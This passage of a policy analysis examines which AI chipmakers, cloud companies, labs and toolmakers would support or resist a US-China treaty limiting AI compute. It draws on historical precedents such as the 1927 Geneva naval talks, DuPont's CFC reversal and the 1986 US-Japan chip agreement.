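| Cloud companies, including Google and Meta | The ceiling | High |
| Toolmakers | The ceiling | Medium |
| OpenAI | The ceiling | Low to medium |
| Anthropic | Uncertain | Low |

The answer is clearest for chipmakers, because a cap would end most of their growth, while parity would at worst fail to help them. Cloud companies have less to gain from parity, but their commitments would make a cap extremely expensive. Toolmakers would also suffer under a cap, but the answer is less certain for them because parity could help or hurt them.

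OpenAI has urgent uses for compute, and its support for keeping chips from China has been unreliable. Its leaders now say they want limits on superintelligence, but their proposal concerns model capabilities, so we can infer little from it about how they would respond to a cap on chips.

Whether Anthropic would resist a domestic cap more than parity with China depends on the cap. The company has already adopted a short waiting period and asked Congress for a longer one, whereas parity would defeat the main purpose of its China policy. So it would almost certainly resist parity harder than a waiting period, and probably harder than a limit on training runs that also bound China. But it might fight a low ceiling on American chips as hard as parity if China were left free to grow, because the ceiling would cut Anthropic's compute and shrink the American lead.

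The conclusion about cloud companies assumes that the AI boom continues. A cap doesn't constrain companies if it is higher than the amount they want to build. If demand for AI fell and data centres were half empty, their owners might even welcome a cap that kept competitors from adding more.

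## What did industries do when earlier limits were negotiated?

Industries have sometimes lobbied for international limits on their own products. American chemical companies supported a treaty that opened their plants to foreign inspectors, and DuPont came to support one that cut production of its own ozone-depleting chemicals. American chipmakers once asked Washington to negotiate a share of Japan's market for them. But American shipbuilders paid a man who worked against a naval agreement. The companies that backed limits either kept their main business or expected a better one to replace it. A low ceiling on compute would shrink chipmakers' main business without offering a better one, so Nvidia's position would be closest to the shipbuilders'.

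### Shipbuilders at Geneva in 1927

The Washington naval treaty of 1922 is probably the best historical precedent for a compute ratio. It fixed the battleship tonnage of the United States, Britain and Japan at a ratio of 5:5:3, with smaller allowances for France and Italy. It didn't limit the number of cruisers, which are smaller, faster warships, so President Calvin Coolidge called a conference at Geneva in 1927 to negotiate a limit. American, British and Japanese delegates talked for six weeks and failed to agree.

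William Shearer, an American publicist, was in Geneva throughout the conference. He spread statistics meant to keep Britain and the United States from agreeing on cruisers, according to Time's *Army & Navy*. Three American shipbuilders were paying him. This became widely known in 1929, when he sued them for another $257,655. The Senate then held hearings from September 1929 to January 1930, which are recorded in the Senate Naval Affairs Committee's *Alleged activities at Geneva Conference* (1930). One shipbuilder's president testified that the three companies had paid Shearer about $46,750 in all, according to the United Press Association's *Big Navies*.

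Shearer gave different accounts of what he had done for the money. In connection with his lawsuit, he said he had spent six-figure sums to "break up" the conference, according to Time's *National Affairs*. But he told the Senate he did not claim to have broken it up (Australian Press Association's *Naval Propagandist*). He had reason to exaggerate his success when suing for his fee and to play it down in front of senators. Bethlehem Steel wrote to President Hoover that its leaders couldn't recall hearing of Shearer before December 1927, four months after the conference ended (The American Presidency Project, 1929).

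Historians have explained the failure without Shearer. *The Road to the 1930 London Naval Conference* gives the immediate cause as America's inability to win concessions from Britain on cruisers. Lisio (2014), in *War at the Peace Table*, puts most of the blame on the British navy's chief, David Beatty, who promised the Americans equality without meaning to grant it. Winston Churchill then worked to make the talks fail, and Coolidge ended them rather than give up eight-inch guns on future cruisers. Lisio's summary of his book doesn't mention Shearer. Shearer may have made the delegates angrier, but they had already disagreed about cruisers at Washington five years earlier.

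The shipbuilders benefited from the failure, whoever caused it. Coolidge began demanding a stronger navy, and in 1928 the House passed a bill for 15 cruisers, which Shearer also lobbied for. The three powers finally agreed on cruiser limits in London in 1930.

The cruiser dispute was partly about how to count ships. Britain wanted many small cruisers, while the United States wanted large ones with heavy guns. Lisio found that Coolidge confidentially offered to compare the fleets by fighting strength, which would have allowed Britain more ships. Converting weak Chinese chips and strong American ones into H100-equivalents is the same kind of solution. Beatty rejected Coolidge's offer, so a sensible unit of measurement doesn't guarantee a deal.

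### Chemical companies and the weapons ban

The Chemical Weapons Convention bans countries from making, stockpiling or using chemical weapons. When the Senate debated ratification in 1997, the Chemical Manufacturers Association lobbied for it. The association's 193 members held more than 90% of American capacity to make basic chemicals, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Industry strongly supports CWC, says treaty reasonable and effective*. The association's president said each senator he visited "acts surprised" to find the industry behind the treaty (Remillard, 1997, *U.S. Chemical Executive Backs Chemical Weapons Convention*). The Senate approved ratification that April.

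The senators' surprise was reasonable, because the treaty affected about 2,000 American companies, many of which would have to file reports and admit inspectors. FindLaw's *The Chemical Weapons Convention* notes that the rules could apply even to makers of ballpoint pens, since some ink solvents are also used to make mustard gas.

But the association's members didn't sell chemical weapons, so the ban itself cost them almost nothing. They could have lost more if the Senate had refused to ratify the treaty, because it restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined. Avoiding those restrictions was probably only part of the motive, since the association had supported the treaty for more than a decade.

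The association had also helped shape the inspection rules, which made them easier to accept. In a 1994 letter reproduced in the Congressional Record (1996), former President George Bush wrote that American negotiators had tried to protect "commercial capabilities" as well as security.

Owners of smaller companies complained to the Senate about the treaty's burden, although an association of mostly small chemical manufacturers supported ratification. The Heritage Foundation's *The Chemical Weapons Convention*, which opposed the treaty, suggested that the big companies hoped to sell more chemicals to countries like Iran.

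### Why DuPont changed its mind

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and expanded insulating foam. In 1974 two chemists proposed that CFCs were destroying the ozone layer, which shields the earth from ultraviolet radiation. DuPont, which had nearly a quarter of the world's production capacity, promised to stop making CFCs if credible research showed a serious threat, but then resisted regulation for 12 years.

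In September 1986 DuPont announced that it would support international limits on CFCs. A year later governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which was to halve CFC production by 2000. DuPont decided in March 1988 to stop making CFCs altogether, and in 1990 the treaty's members agreed to a complete phase-out.

DuPont said that it had followed the science (Glas, in *Du Pont's position on CFCs*), which is partly true. In 1986 its scientists found that growing production would damage the ozone layer in almost every scenario they tested, and its 1988 decision came within a week of a report showing ozone losses over the northern hemisphere. But DuPont had long treated scientific uncertainty as a reason to wait, and in 1986 scientists were still arguing about what had caused the newly discovered Antarctic ozone hole.

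Another explanation is that DuPont expected to make money from substitutes. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) shows that CFCs had become a poor business, with too many factories and prices that had not risen in real terms for over a decade. DuPont expected substitutes to sell for five to ten times as much, with fewer competitors. Customers wouldn't pay that while CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to restrict CFCs. According to Dialogue Earth, the head of DuPont's CFC division spoke in 1988 of a "billion-pound market", measured by weight.

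Substitutes don't explain the timing, however. DuPont identified several in the 1970s but stopped funding the research in the early 1980s, when the threat of regulation faded. The ozone hole revived that threat. By 1986 officials at the Environmental Protection Agency were saying publicly that only an immediate 85% cut in production would stop chlorine building up in the atmosphere. DuPont's environmental manager for CFCs thought strict American rules were inevitable unless the industry acted.

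DuPont had seen American manufacturers lose about 20% of the world market in the 1970s, when the United States banned CFCs in most aerosols and European manufacturers kept selling. A treaty would restrict the Europeans too. According to *Du Pont*, a hostile account by Greenpeace, the company told Congress in 1987 that no crisis "demands unilateral regulation". Maxwell and Briscoe report that DuPont's support for the treaty depended on assurances that European producers wouldn't gain an advantage.

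Fear of American rules is therefore the best explanation for why DuPont changed its position in 1986, though it could afford to do so because of substitutes. The change also made stricter rules easier to pass, because regulators had a much stronger case for a full phase-out once the industry admitted that it could develop substitutes within five years.

DuPont gained less than it had hoped. Electronics companies, among its most profitable customers, switched to cleaning circuit boards with water-based solutions or stopped needing to clean them. Congress taxed the windfall profits from scarce CFCs and restricted some of the substitutes.

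### A fifth of Japan's chip market

In 1984 American companies had 83% of the chip market at home and 55% in Europe, but only 11% in Japan. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), which now represents Nvidia and AMD, asked the US government for help in June 1985. It wanted Japanese companies to stop selling chips at prices it considered unfairly low, and a measurable increase in American sales in Japan (Irwin 1996, *Trade Politics and the Semiconductor Industry*). During the negotiations with Japan, SIA representatives often sat in the next room, ready to tell American officials what the industry could accept.

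In the September 1986 agreement, Japan promised to prevent underpriced exports to the United States. In a secret side letter, it recognized the American industry's "expectation" that foreign companies would reach "at least slightly above 20 percent of the Japanese market in five years" (*The U.S.-Japan Agreement of 1986 on Semiconductor Products, Side Letter*, 1986). Japan said this could happen but didn't quite promise that it would.

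The two governments soon disagreed over what Japan had agreed to do. In April 1987 President Reagan put 100% tariffs on $300 million of Japanese goods, partly because the foreign share of Japan's chip market had hardly moved from 8.5%. The share reached 20.2% at the end of 1992. Irwin thinks pressure from Japan's trade ministry on chip buyers and a larger American presence in Japan probably account for the gradual rise.

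The price rules had worse results. To keep export prices up, the ministry pushed Japanese companies to make and export fewer chips. This helped make memory chips scarce when demand surged in 1988, and Japanese companies made about $1.2 billion that year on one type alone. American computer makers had to pay the higher prices. IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem formed a lobbying group in 1989, and the two governments dropped the price rules in 1991. They kept the 20% figure and moved it into the agreement's main text, with a statement that it was not a guarantee.

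Chipmakers were divided at the start. IBM made chips but also bought many, and it joined other large buyers in stopping the SIA from asking for import restraints in its petition. Chip equipment makers publicly opposed the petition because Japanese factories were their best customers. American equipment makers have a similar interest in Chinese factories today.

### Would AI companies have a substitute to sell?

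Four cases can't prove a general rule, but they suggest some conditions that make limits acceptable to companies. The most important condition for DuPont was having something else to sell. People would still need refrigerators after a CFC ban, and DuPont could supply the new coolant. A ceiling on compute, by contrast, would limit the service itself, whichever chip provides it. If Nvidia sold a chip twice as fast, the buyer would use up its allowance twice as quickly.

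The details of a treaty could change this. If it counted chips instead of computing power, Nvidia could sell fewer chips but make them faster and more expensive, much as DuPont planned to sell smaller volumes at higher prices. But such a treaty wouldn't keep the compute ratio steady. A treaty could also require every chip to have built-in tracking, which would force owners to replace their old ones. Nvidia would then get a wave of orders until everyone had complied.

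Nvidia also has much more to lose. CFCs were a barely profitable part of a large chemical company's business, while data centre products supplied 93% of Nvidia's revenue in its latest quarter.

### What if the United States stayed out?

American chemical companies could have lost trade if the United States had stayed outside the Chemical Weapons Convention. China couldn't threaten American AI companies in the same way, because they don't depend on Chinese AI chips and many Chinese companies want American ones. China could withhold some materials, but it can already do that without a treaty.

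America's allies could impose a much bigger penalty. If Taiwan and the Netherlands joined a compute treaty that barred TSMC and ASML from supplying outsiders, Nvidia would have a strong reason to want the United States to join. But neither government is likely to try this against Washington's wishes, and both companies rely on American technology.

### Could Nvidia get a guaranteed share of China's market?

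A reserved share could make a ratio attractive to chipmakers. In the earlier hypothetical example, parity under a high ceiling helped them only if they won some of China's new orders, and a treaty could reserve half of those orders for them.

The Japanese case shows how hard it would be to make such a promise work. Japan was an ally that sold a great deal to the United States, and it still took six years and punitive tariffs to get foreign companies to 20% of its chip market. China is a rival that has been holding back H200s its own companies had ordered. In 1986 Washington wanted American companies to sell more chips abroad, whereas much of its current China policy is meant to stop them from selling chips there.

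The 1986 agreement also put no ceiling on American production. It is good evidence that chipmakers like guaranteed sales, but it doesn't show that they would accept a cap in exchange.

Higher prices might again turn buyers against a deal. The computer makers took more than two years to organize, but today's cloud companies already have large lobbying operations. Cloud companies that own many chips might welcome scarcity, as the earlier example suggested. In that case, the strongest protests would come from their customers, including AI labs.

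### Would inspections be tolerable?

AI companies would have more reason to cheat on a compute limit than chemical companies had to cheat on the chemical weapons ban. AI companies badly want compute, whereas most chemical companies had no wish to make the weapons that inspectors were checking for.

Data centre inspections might be less intrusive than chemical plant inspections. An inspector can count chips without seeing a customer's data or a lab's model, whereas a visit to a chemical plant might reveal a secret process. This advantage disappears if the treaty counts compute by user. Nvidia's tracking software could help with the counting. The chemical industry's experience suggests involving companies while governments are still writing the rules, although companies that oppose the whole treaty could use that access to weaken it.

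### Do companies expect limits anyway?

DuPont compared the CFC treaty with the American rules it expected. AI companies don't yet have to make that comparison, because Congress isn't close to passing a ceiling on chips. A frightening accident could change this quickly, as the discovery of the ozone hole did for CFCs.

If a domestic cap did become likely, labs and cloud companies might follow DuPont, which had lost sales to European competitors under American rules on CFCs, and ask for a treaty that also bound their foreign rivals. Chipmakers might not, because under a purely American cap on compute they could still sell to any Chinese customers they were allowed to serve.

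### Who would save money?

The Washington treaty also let governments spend less by limiting their fleets, an advantage that a compute ratio lacks. Fanning (1994), in *Peace and Disarmament*, names the wish to save money as a principal reason for the 1921–22 conference. The navy was the largest single expense in both the Japanese and American national budgets.

Private companies pay for most American AI compute, so a ceiling would save the government little, and it would reduce tax revenue if it hurt the industry's profits. Washington would therefore need another reason to negotiate, most likely fear of what AI could do. The Geneva naval talks suggest that a government's reason for negotiating matters more than lobbying, because they could have failed over cruisers even if the shipbuilders had never hired Shearer.

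## Which companies would back a negotiated ratio, and which would fight it?

Nvidia and Anthropic have opposed each other over chip exports for almost two years, but both would probably fight a treaty that set a low ceiling on American compute. Supporters of export controls would probably split over any treaty that ended the American lead, because some mainly fear China and others mainly fear AI itself. No company has publicly taken a position on a compute ratio, so these are predictions.

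### Four possible deals

Suppose negotiators are considering four deals:

- **A large American lead.** The United States may hold ten times as much compute as China, with no fixed ceiling, and export controls stay in place.
- **Parity through sales.** China may buy American chips until it has as much compute as the United States.
- **Parity through cuts.** American companies give up compute until the two countries are equal.
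- **A freeze.** Neither country may add compute, although companies may replace worn-out chips with equivalent ones.

In the table, "guess" marks a prediction based almost entirely on a company's interests, with no statement or past lobbying to support it. The chipmakers column relies mostly on Nvidia's record because AMD has said less in public.

| Deal | Chipmakers | Anthropic | Other labs | Cloud companies | Toolmakers |
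|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large US lead | Accept | Support | Support weakly (guess) | Accept (guess) | Oppose weakly (guess) |
| Parity through sales | Support quietly | Oppose strongly | Oppose weakly (guess) | Oppose while chips are scarce | Divided (guess) |
| Parity through cuts | Oppose strongly | Oppose strongly | Oppose strongly (guess) | Oppose strongly | Oppose strongly (guess) |
| Freeze | Oppose strongly | Might accept (guess) | Oppose, Google least (guess) | Oppose | Oppose strongly (guess) |

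### A lead that Beijing wouldn't sign

A ten-to-one ratio would hardly restrict American companies. The United States hosts about seven times as much compute as China, so China would have to stop adding chips until the American total had grown by about 40%. That would take about four months at the threefold annual growth that CNAS expects. After that, China could add one unit of compute for every ten that American companies added.

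Anthropic would have the clearest reason to support this deal. By the earlier estimate, a ten-to-one ratio gives a lead of about 12 months, the minimum Anthropic wants. Amodei also wants Washington to seek coordination with China on AI safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and this deal fits that description best of the four.

Nvidia would probably have fought the deal in 2025, but that would be harder now. On November 30, 2026, Nvidia said it trusted Congress and the administration to set limits on which chips go to "countries of concern and in what quantities". It also backed legislation to support the new rule on rented compute. Three days later, Jensen Huang told senators that American buyers should be first in line for the best chips and get more than buyers anywhere else (Huang, 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). A large American lead satisfies both conditions. Nvidia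 already expects no data centre compute revenue from China this quarter, so the deal would reduce its possible future sales more than its current income.

Cloud companies might lose some Chinese customers, but they could keep building. Toolmakers would like the deal less, because it would keep the limits on their machines and give China less reason to build new factories.

The main obstacle is China. The law professor Peter Salib argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) that Beijing won't agree to a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place.

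The political scientist Robert Putnam described this kind of difficulty in a 1988 article, *Diplomacy and Domestic Politics*. He compared international negotiation to a two-level game, in which a negotiator has to agree on terms with a foreign government and also get consent from the groups at home that must approve them. A country's "win-set" is Putnam's name for all the terms those groups would accept. Two countries can make a lasting deal only if their win-sets overlap.

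If the Senate would reject any ratio below five to one and China's leaders would reject any above two to one, no deal would be possible, however well the negotiators got on. A small win-set can help a negotiator, who can truthfully say that the Senate would never accept less. But it can also rule out any deal, especially if the other side's win-set is small too.

Salib thinks Washington should therefore be ready to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal. In Putnam's terms, the threat would enlarge China's win-set by making it more painful to go without a deal. Carrying out the threat by restricting more exports could also create new opponents in America, including the toolmakers that still earn billions in China.

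### Who wants China to catch up by buying chips?

Chipmakers have the strongest financial reason to support parity through sales, as long as Chinese companies actually buy American chips. But Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang can't easily endorse equality after telling the Senate that America should have access to more advanced chips than anyone else. Nvidia would more likely ask for a bigger Chinese quota and avoid the word "parity". Its years of lobbying are good evidence that it wants the sales, but we can only guess how openly it would support such a treaty.

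Anthropic would be the loudest corporate opponent. In *2028*, Anthropic says America's main task is to avoid wasting its advantage and "not to make it easier for the CCP to catch up". OpenAI would probably oppose the deal too, but might go quiet again if the president supported it. Microsoft and Amazon backed a bill in 2025 that would have put them ahead of foreign buyers, so they would probably object to a large new Chinese customer during a shortage. Toolmakers would divide according to whether they could sell machines to China.

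Chinese companies would disagree among themselves too. Putnam noticed that groups in different countries sometimes want the same result from a negotiation and press their own governments for it. ByteDance and Tencent ordered H200s, so they share Nvidia's interest in the trade. Huawei gains when Nvidia's chips stay out of China, so on this point it wants the same result as Anthropic, for opposite reasons. Beijing's import limits in 2026 mostly favoured Huawei. Parity through sales would therefore require Beijing to overrule the chip industry it has been protecting, and Washington to overrule Anthropic.

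### Old opponents on the same side

Nvidia and Anthropic would both oppose parity reached by cutting American compute. Nvidia would lose most of its sales, and Anthropic would lose both compute and the American lead. Cloud companies would have to give up chips they had already paid for. The companies could oppose the cuts without forming an alliance or agreeing on a reason. Nvidia could argue for protecting American technology, while Anthropic could warn about authoritarian governments. Hearing the same advice from two companies that usually disagree might persuade senators more than a joint letter would.

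A freeze would be a harder choice for Anthropic, because it would preserve the US lead. If neither country could add compute, China could catch up only through better algorithms. At fourfold algorithmic progress a year, it would need about 17 months to close a seven-to-one gap, compared with about 10 months without an agreement. Amodei has also said he would support a verifiable pause that included China, Betz reported.

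But Amodei was talking about AI development, and a freeze on chips would also limit how many customers Anthropic could serve. Anthropic rents much of its compute from Google. Once nobody could add chips, Google would have to choose between renting its chips to Anthropic and giving them to its own lab, Google DeepMind. A freeze would therefore hurt Google less than the labs that own few chips, and it could let a competitor decide how much compute Anthropic gets. Anthropic might still accept a freeze, but that is a guess.

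The campaign for export controls could split over either kind of parity, and perhaps over a freeze. Conservative groups, foreign policy hawks and people worried about AI safety can all support the three chip bills now before Congress without agreeing on why China shouldn't have the chips. Those who mainly fear the Chinese government have no reason to accept equality, however strict the ceiling, but those who mainly fear losing control of AI might accept it, because two equal countries moving slowly could be safer than one racing ahead.

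The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's treaty draft, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, reflects the second view, since it would have the United States and China lead a coalition together. The Institute for Progress is somewhere in between. It supports chip controls but also recommends that the US government use its AI talks with China to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. It might back a freeze but reject parity.

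Even Anthropic could be divided. Some of its employees signed the July letter on pacing AI research and may care more about slowing down than about keeping America ahead. Amodei, however, has ranked authoritarian governments first among his fears.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle published an explanation of why some regulations attract odd combinations of supporters. Parts of the American South banned liquor sales on Sundays. Baptists supported the bans for moral reasons, and bootleggers, who sold liquor illegally, benefited because their legal competitors had to close. A politician could vote for the ban, cite the Baptists' reasons in public and please both groups. Yandle thought that rules with both kinds of support were more likely to pass and last.

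Export controls have both moral and commercial backers. Hawks and safety groups make the moral arguments, while labs get weaker Chinese rivals and cloud companies get more chips. Anthropic belongs in both groups. Amodei makes the moral case, but Karpf notes that Anthropic was also boasting of a $30 trillion potential market as it prepared to sell shares. Yandle's idea implies that this combination will be politically strong, but we can't use it to tell which motive matters more to Anthropic or whether Amodei is sincere.

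It also helps explain why some of the four deals have better prospects than others. A large American lead would attract both kinds of supporter. Parity through sales has a bootlegger in Nvidia but very few Baptists, since hardly anyone in Washington argues that China deserves equal AI. Some safety campaigners might support parity through cuts, but no large American company would make money from it.

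A freeze would do better than cuts on this test. In an October 2026 AP-NORC poll, 64% of Americans said AI was developing too fast (josefely 2026, *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?*). Owners of existing chips could also charge higher rents if nobody could add more. Cloud companies would probably still oppose a freeze because they have committed so much money to growth, but if one began to look inevitable, they could find a way to profit from it.

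Cloud companies would want a freeze that stopped their competitors' construction but left their own chips free to run, much as bootleggers wanted liquor shops closed on Sunday but didn't want people to stop drinking. The companies would therefore care a lot about the details of the rule, and would fight hardest over whether a half-built data centre counted as existing capacity.

### Could inspectors count the chips?

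None of these deals would work unless each country could check how much compute the other had. Inspectors could start with the records of TSMC, which makes about 90% of the world's most advanced AI chips, according to the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025). Those records would cover most new chips on the American side, but they wouldn't cover chips made by Chinese factories or show where a chip went after its first sale. Inspectors would also have to visit Chinese factories and both countries' data centres, or have chips report their locations.

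In 2025, Nvidia strongly opposed building such controls into its chips. That July, Chinese regulators summoned the company over alleged back doors in the H20, while members of Congress were proposing to make chips trackable. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, replied in August with an article called *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware.* He argued that hackers could exploit a remote shut-off built into a chip, and that including one would damage trust in American technology. He made an exception for optional software that the owner controls, like the feature that finds a lost phone.

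By the end of November 2026, Nvidia had announced that neoclouds outside the United States would have to use its tracking software, Fleet Intelligence. It hasn't said whether they must also install it on older equipment. Earlier that month, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia* described a report that cloud providers in the region must join a monitoring programme to become official partners.

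Nvidia has changed its position less than this suggests. 快科技's *英伟达出手！强制海外客户部署GPU定位工具* (2026) points out that Fleet Intelligence is neither a GPS device built into the chip nor a remote shut-off, so Nvidia can require it and still oppose everything Reber called a kill switch. Nvidia did concede that the software would no longer be optional for foreign neoclouds. This does Nvidia little harm, because the tool is free, according to Martin's *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (2026), and customers with few other places to buy chips will probably install it.

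The programme should make inspection somewhat easier for Nvidia to accept. Nvidia can no longer say that checking locations is impractical, and it would have a working product if a treaty required one. Smaller chipmakers might not have one, so Nvidia could gain from the requirement.

Still, Fleet Intelligence falls far short of a treaty inspection system. It covers just over 100,000 chips, probably about 1% of the world's AI compute or less. Nvidia hasn't given a start date for the new requirement, and location checks are accurate to about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026), which cites CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. That is accurate enough to distinguish Malaysia from most of mainland China, but not one data centre from its neighbour, so it wouldn't settle who owns or uses a chip.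 Smugglers also have no reason to install the software, and if a chip stops reporting, inspectors can't tell from the software where it went.

An even bigger difference is who sees the results. Nvidia's programme helps American officials check on foreign companies. Under a treaty, Chinese or international inspectors would also check American data centres, and neither Nvidia nor the big cloud companies have said publicly whether they would allow that. Cloud companies would probably accept a count of their chips more readily than an inspection of what the chips were doing, which could expose their customers' secrets. China might also object, since its regulators were suspicious of Nvidia's hardware in 2025 and are unlikely to welcome American software that reports from Chinese data centres.

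Anthropic has given outsiders the most access, similar to what its employees have. But those outsiders are evaluators from METR, an American nonprofit, and Anthropic could trust them with secrets it would never show a Chinese official. In his September essay, Amodei supported trying to coordinate with authoritarian governments only "while taking seriously the challenges of verifying compliance".

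Toolmakers could help inspectors, because their engineers visit chip factories to service machines and may learn roughly how much the factories can produce. The MATCH Act would restrict those visits in China, which might slow Chinese chip production but could also make it harder to measure.

### Concessions that could win companies over

An exemption for running finished models would probably win the most support. The treaty would then limit only the compute labs use to develop models, so chipmakers could keep selling chips for serving customers, and cloud companies could fill their data centres. Labs would still dislike the limit on research, but they could earn more from their existing models. Scher and colleagues also want to preserve access to current AI applications while stopping dangerous advances.

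However, the same chips can train a model one day and serve customers the next. Labs also do much of their training by having a model attempt problems and then rewarding its good answers, so part of training is running the model. Inspectors would have to find out what each data centre was doing, which is harder and more intrusive than counting its chips. And if either government broke the agreement, it could quickly move exempt chips to training. The exemption would win over companies but make the ratio less reliable.

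The government could also pay companies for capacity they couldn't use. This would help cloud companies and the labs that have signed long leases, but not chipmakers, who would mostly be losing future orders. Paying for even a tenth of the five largest companies' commitments would cost about $300 billion, which Congress would have to give to some of the richest companies in the world. Letting companies finish the data centres they had already contracted for would cost less, but it would mean a higher ceiling.

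Licensed sales within China's quota would appeal to chipmakers, but only modestly if the quota was small. At a ratio of ten to one, China could add 10 units for every 100 that American companies added. If American chipmakers supplied half of those 10, their orders would rise by 5%. That might be enough for Nvidia to support a deal with a large American lead instead of reluctantly staying out of it, but it wouldn't make up for a low ceiling.

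The sales would also lose the deal some supporters. Amodei opposes selling China any powerful chips, and many hawks agree with him. Nvidia's support doesn't help much in Congress at the moment. Members of both parties responded with "fury" when the company reinstated Huang (Mascaro and Jalonick, 2026, *Fury in Congress over Huang's reinstatement as lawmakers move forward with hearings*). A president who won over Nvidia but lost the hawks would probably end up with fewer votes.

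Members of the agreement could also penalise countries that stayed out. If American data centres couldn't grow, their customers might move to a country that hadn't signed. Members could prevent this by refusing to sell chips and chipmaking machines to non-members, which would reassure cloud companies and labs. Amodei proposed something similar in June 2026, a coalition of democracies that would share supply chains and keep adversaries out, according to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*. A compute treaty could use the same method with China as a member. Chipmakers and toolmakers would lose sales in any country that stayed out, so they would want as many countries as possible to join.

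### Does it have to be a treaty?

The United States and China have begun to make small agreements about AI. Talks in May ended with nothing signed (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). In September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents (ABC News, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*, 2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Trump and Xi had also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). These agreements don't limit what companies can buy or build, so companies had little reason to object.

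If a compute ratio took the form of a treaty, the companies that opposed it would have a good chance of stopping it. Under the Constitution, a treaty needs the consent of two-thirds of the senators present, so if all 100 vote, 34 can block it. The Chemical Weapons Convention got 74 votes in 1997 with the main industry association lobbying for it. A compute treaty would need almost as many, with much of the industry probably lobbying against it. A treaty that sought parity through chip sales to China would be especially hard to pass. *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (Mollman, 2026) reports that Senator Tim Scott opened Huang's hearing by saying that "profit will never come before patriotism". A treaty would need votes from senators like him.

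A president can avoid the two-thirds vote by signing an executive agreement. In Putnam's terms, this enlarges the American win-set, because fewer people have to consent. But an executive agreement can't override a law, so it couldn't lift the Blackwell ban in the AI OVERWATCH Act if Congress passes that bill. The next president could also abandon the agreement, which gives Beijing less reason to make lasting concessions.

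The president would probably also need a law to limit how many chips American companies may own. An executive agreement might therefore be enough for a ratio that preserves a large American lead, since it would restrict American companies little, but not for one that requires cuts or a freeze. Congress can approve an agreement through ordinary legislation, as it did with the 1972 missile accord with the Soviet Union. It then asked that any later treaty not leave America with lower limits than the Soviets. Congress might not accept equal limits on compute, because America starts far ahead.

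The choice of procedure would also affect which companies had the most influence. Nvidia has had its best results with the president, so an executive agreement that allowed more chip sales would suit it. Anthropic would be better off with a treaty, which it could block by persuading only 34 senators to vote no.
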